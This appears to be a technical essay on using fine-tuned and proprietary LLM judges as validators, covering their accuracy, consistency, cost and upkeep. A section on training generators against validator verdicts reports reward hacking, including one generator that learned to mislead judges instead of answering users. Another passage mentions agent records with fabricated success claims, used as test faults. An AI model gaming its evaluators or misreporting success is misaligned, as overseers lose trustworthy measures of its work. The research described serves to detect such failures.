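A trained judge is much less reliable outside its original task. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2025) tested four open judges of 7 or 13 billion parameters on each other's test sets and on several new ones. It reports that the judges surpassed GPT-4 on their own test sets but fell behind it elsewhere. The evidence that they fell behind is much stronger than the evidence that they surpassed GPT-4.

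| Judge | Who labelled its own test set | Judge's score | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | GPT-4 | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM-7B | people | 69.0% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J-13B | people | 53.6% | 56.9% |
| Prometheus-13B | GPT-4 | 0.86 (correlation) | 0.74 (correlation) |

Only Prometheus clearly beat GPT-4, and it did so at predicting scores that GPT-4 had assigned. Prometheus was also trained on GPT-4's scores, so it probably learned to match how that particular version scored with that particular prompt.

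None of the four judges had trained on conversations with several turns, and they were right on these 49% to 55% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4. When the wrong answer was more fluent or more detailed than the right one, the judges chose correctly 17% to 47% of the time, which is worse than chance, while GPT-4 did so 64% to 77% of the time. The judges seem to have learned to favor polished answers, a rule that usually works but fails on pairs like these.

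Rewriting the instructions didn't help much either. When Huang and colleagues asked Auto-J to judge toxicity or factual accuracy, it did about as well as it had with its original, general prompt. The new instructions did make a difference on one of the five tests, which concerned safety. They also trained DeBERTa, a much smaller encoder, on the four judges' data. It matched the larger models on three of the four test sets, and on JudgeLM's test set its verdicts were much closer to the larger models' verdicts than to GPT-4's. They conclude that fine-tuning had turned the judges into task-specific classifiers.

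Specializing in one task is a serious fault in a general-purpose judge, but it's what the developer of a validator wants. It also means that a developer can't turn a validator trained to find missing diagrams into one that finds ambiguous wording just by editing its prompt.

The four judges in that study date from 2023 and early 2024, but later specialised models have similar limits. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) compared 37 general models with five specialised ones on 534 items covering eight tasks, from spotting harmful advice to checking facts against a reference. Prometheus 2 behaved unexpectedly with any prompt other than its developers' own, and the four safety classifiers were designed for fixed labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". The researchers conclude that most specialised models are too limited to serve as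 general judges. One person labelled all the items, so small differences in the results mean little.

Fine-tuned judges did better in a test of consistency. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. They counted how often swapping the order changed the preference, and how many preferences would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. Fine-tuning had made most of the six specialised judges more consistent. Even the best general models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, contradicted themselves in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases.

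Across 13 general models, the consistency scores correlated strongly with accuracy on two human-labeled benchmarks, although a judge that always preferred the longer answer would also be perfectly consistent. Feng and colleagues think that judges contradict themselves because they apply a slightly different standard to each pair. Having a model write explicit criteria before judging reduced contradictions between the two orders by 16%. Fine-tuning may help for the same reason, by giving the judge one standard for every pair.

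### When the generator learns from the verdicts

The analysis so far assumes that the generator doesn't change in response to the validator. That assumption fails if developers use the validator's verdicts as a reward for training the generator. Training then favours whatever the validator accepts, including invalid items.

The earlier validator accepts 90% of valid exam questions and 20% of invalid ones. If 70% of the questions are valid, it accepts 69% of them all, with a purity of 91%. Suppose it also accepts 90% of the invalid questions that have two correct options. If training shifts the generator's mistakes towards that fault until all its invalid questions have it, the developer will see the acceptance rate rise from 69% to 90%. But the generator will still write only 70% valid questions, and the purity of the accepted ones will have fallen to 70%.

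Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, observed this in a controlled experiment. A strong open model with about 120 billion parameters scored answers, and small Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters were trained to predict its scores. The team then trained generators to get high scores from the small judges, and had the strong model score the results independently.

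When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, most generators eventually got nearly the maximum score from them. The strong model's scores for those generators rose at first and then fell. A larger judge delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Measuring the judges' accuracy beforehand didn't reveal the problem, since the 14-billion-parameter judge had agreed closely with the strong model on ordinary answers, with an alpha of 0.88.

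Training judges on the strong model's own reasoning only appeared to solve the problem. The generators trained with these judges scored highly with the strong model too, but when Liu and colleagues read the output of the most successful one, they found that it had learned to mislead judges instead of answering the user. The same tricks worked on a proprietary judge that was not used in the training. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that a generator has improved, and people need to read some of its output.

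Milder versions of the problem can occur without reinforcement learning. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier did worse when it chose among too many candidate solutions. A developer who keeps rewriting the generator's prompt to raise the acceptance rate also selects for the validator's mistakes, but more slowly.

As a precaution, a developer can test the validator on deliberately damaged items before using it as a reward. Sanayei and colleagues did this with 637 pairs of agent records, each containing a clean record and one with an added fault, such as a fabricated claim of success. Their verifier caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean records. For exam questions, a developer could remove a diagram from a valid question or change an option so that two are correct. The test covers only faults somebody thought of, so it doesn't replace labelling a random sample of accepted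 items throughout training.

### The cost of a check

Kumar reports that, at early 2026 prices, checking 1,000 biomedical claims cost $1.30 with GPT-4o, $0.575 with GPT-5 and about $0.03 with a local fine-tuned model. Training that model cost at most $0.35, which the savings over GPT-4o would repay after fewer than 300 checks. The labels came from existing datasets and cost nothing.

Most developers have to pay for labels. The number of checks needed to recover the investment is

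checks = (cost of labels + cost of training) / (proprietary cost per check − local cost per check)

If 1,000 training labels cost $1 each, which is an assumption and not a figure from the study, this gives

($1,000 + $0.35) / ($0.00130 − $0.00003) ≈ 790,000

The calculation excludes test labels because a developer also needs them to assess a prompted judge. If each new generator requires another 1,000 training labels, it raises the break-even volume by about 790,000 checks. A service that changes generators twice a year would have to check more than 4,000 items a day to break even.

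Many projects are far too small for this to matter. Checking a bank of 5,000 exam questions once would cost $6.50 at GPT-4o's rate.

Proprietary models have also become much cheaper. UsagePricing, which tracks list prices, put GPT-4o at $2.50 per million input tokens in March 2026, so Kumar's figure implies roughly 500 tokens per check. In October, CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* listed GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheapest models, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges half as much for batches that don't need an immediate answer. ModelCompare's *Gemini Flash-Lite Latest* lists Google's low-cost model at $0.25 for input and $1.50 for output. Google's Gemini 4 Argon is much more expensive, at $4 and $20 since 1 December 2026.

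The table applies these prices to a check with 500 input tokens. Immediate verdicts use about 5 output tokens, and reasoned ones are assumed to use 500. The local model still costs $0.0292 per 1,000 checks, and the labels still cost $1,000.

| Proprietary judge | Cost per 1,000 checks | Checks needed to repay the labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Kumar's figure | $1.30 | 790,000 |
| GPT-5, Kumar's figure | $0.58 | 1.8 million |
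| Gemini Flash-Lite, immediate verdict | $0.13 | 10 million |
| GPT-6 Luna, immediate verdict | $0.05 | 43 million |
| GPT-6 Luna, immediate verdict, in batches | $0.03 | no saving |
| GPT-6 Luna, reasoning first | $0.30 | 3.7 million |
| Gemini 4 Argon, reasoning first | $12.00 | 84,000 |

The local figure is approximate, because Kumar gives the same cost for a 7-billion-parameter model as for a small encoder, and the encoder should be much cheaper to run. But even if the local model ran for free, replacing GPT-6 Luna with it would take 19 million checks to recover the cost of the labels. A local model can also cost far more than $0.03 if its hardware sits idle. A GPU rented at $0.50 an hour costs $360 a month, or $3.60 per 1,000 checks if the developer runs only 100,000 that month.

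The comparison should use the cheapest proprietary model that passes the developer's own test. If GPT-6 Luna is accurate enough with full guidelines and a few examples, training a validator won't save money at ordinary volumes. If only a reasoning model is accurate enough, a small validator that can match it will quickly save enough to cover the cost of its labels. But small validators have done worst on tasks that require reasoning.

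Labels from a language model cost very little. At the price Xie and colleagues paid for GPT-4o, 1,000 labels would cost about 65 cents, and using the validator instead of GPT-4o would recover that cost in fewer than 1,000 checks. But a validator trained on those labels would be a cheaper copy of GPT-4o, probably with the same systematic errors.

Differences in accuracy can easily matter more than any of these prices. Suppose each invalid question that reaches students costs $1 to find and fix, and a validator lets through two fewer invalid questions per 100 checked than the cheap proprietary judge, without rejecting more valid ones. The validator then saves $20 per 1,000 checks and covers the cost of its labels after 50,000 checks. A small but real lead in accuracy may therefore justify training a validator even if its checks cost as much as the judge's.

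### Privacy, fixed versions and upkeep

Some organisations can't send their text to a vendor at any price. Kumar gives clinical settings as an example, and a university may be unwilling to share unpublished exam questions. A local validator keeps the text inside the organisation. Vendors offer some protection, and Google says that it doesn't use paying customers' content to improve its products, but they still receive the text.

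A local model also stays the same until its owner changes it. Kumar points out that vendors can update a model without notice, which may make earlier results impossible to reproduce. If a validator decides which items enter a dataset over several years, a change in the validator could look like a change in the data. Vendors can also change their prices. The price of Gemini 4 Argon doubled when a promotion ended on 1 December, and Google plans to double the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash on 1 January 2027.

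In return, the owner of a local validator has to keep the server running, notice when the generator changes and arrange for new labels. Two days of an engineer's time a year at $500 a day would cost as much as the original 1,000 labels. A developer using a prompted judge can often switch to a better model by changing one line of code, though the new model also needs testing.

A reasonable routine is to label about 400 randomly chosen items whenever the generator, its prompt or its source material changes. If the validator still meets its purity target, nothing else is needed. If it doesn't, Singh and colleagues' results suggest labelling more of the new output and retraining from the base model. They didn't test training on a mixture of old and new labels, but it's worth trying because the old labels are already paid for.

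Between these tests, a sudden change in the acceptance rate or average confidence can be an early warning. A stable acceptance rate is less informative, because the number of valid questions the validator rejects and the number of invalid ones it accepts could be rising equally.

### Sending only uncertain items to a stronger model

A developer can use both a validator and a proprietary model. The validator can decide the clear cases and pass on the rest, as Jev did in Li and colleagues' tests. An earlier version of *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by sending GPT-4 the half of the items on which a trained judge was least confident. The published version left out the experiment.

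| Judge | Alone | With GPT-4 on the least confident half | GPT-4 on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 69.7% | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| Auto-J-13B | 69.1% | 77.2% | 78.9% |

The figures are averages over four test sets, three of them from outside each judge's own training project. The combination came within two points of GPT-4 for half the API cost. It worked because confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. On PandaLM's test set, JudgeLM was right about 80% of the time on the half of the examples where it was more confident, compared with 68% on a random half.

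The savings can be much larger with a stronger and more expensive model. If a local validator passes on 10% of its items to Gemini 4 Argon, the average cost is $0.03 + 0.10 × $12, or $1.23 per 1,000 checks instead of $12. With GPT-6 Luna as the first stage, the total would be about $1.25, so a developer needs a reason other than price to choose the local model.

The share of items to pass on depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a wrong verdict costs $1, the stronger model is wrong on 5% of the items it receives, and each of its checks costs $0.012. Passing an item on is worthwhile if

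(chance that the validator is wrong − 0.05) × $1 > $0.012

which means whenever the validator is less than about 94% sure of its verdict. The 5% should come from a test on uncertain items, because they are usually harder than average for the stronger model too.

This rule works only if the validator's probabilities are well calibrated. Subramanian found that a small open model's confidence predicted its errors less well than stronger decision models' confidence predicted theirs. Calibration can also fail after a change of generator, when the validator is most likely to be wrong. A validator that has learned a labeller's blind spot will usually be confident when it repeats the mistake, so those items won't reach the stronger model. Also sending the stronger model a random 1% of the confident verdicts would add about $0.12 per 1,000 checks and would help reveal both problems, if the stronger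 model doesn't share the blind spot.

A small validator could save the most money where careful checking is expensive. Sanayei and colleagues' verifier cost about 12 cents per criterion with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly 90 times as much as one of Kumar's GPT-4o checks. If a small validator could reliably settle a fifth of those criteria, it would repay the cost of 1,000 labels after about 43,000 checks. Nobody has yet shown that a small model can do this, and the model would need access to the same files and records as the verifier it replaced.
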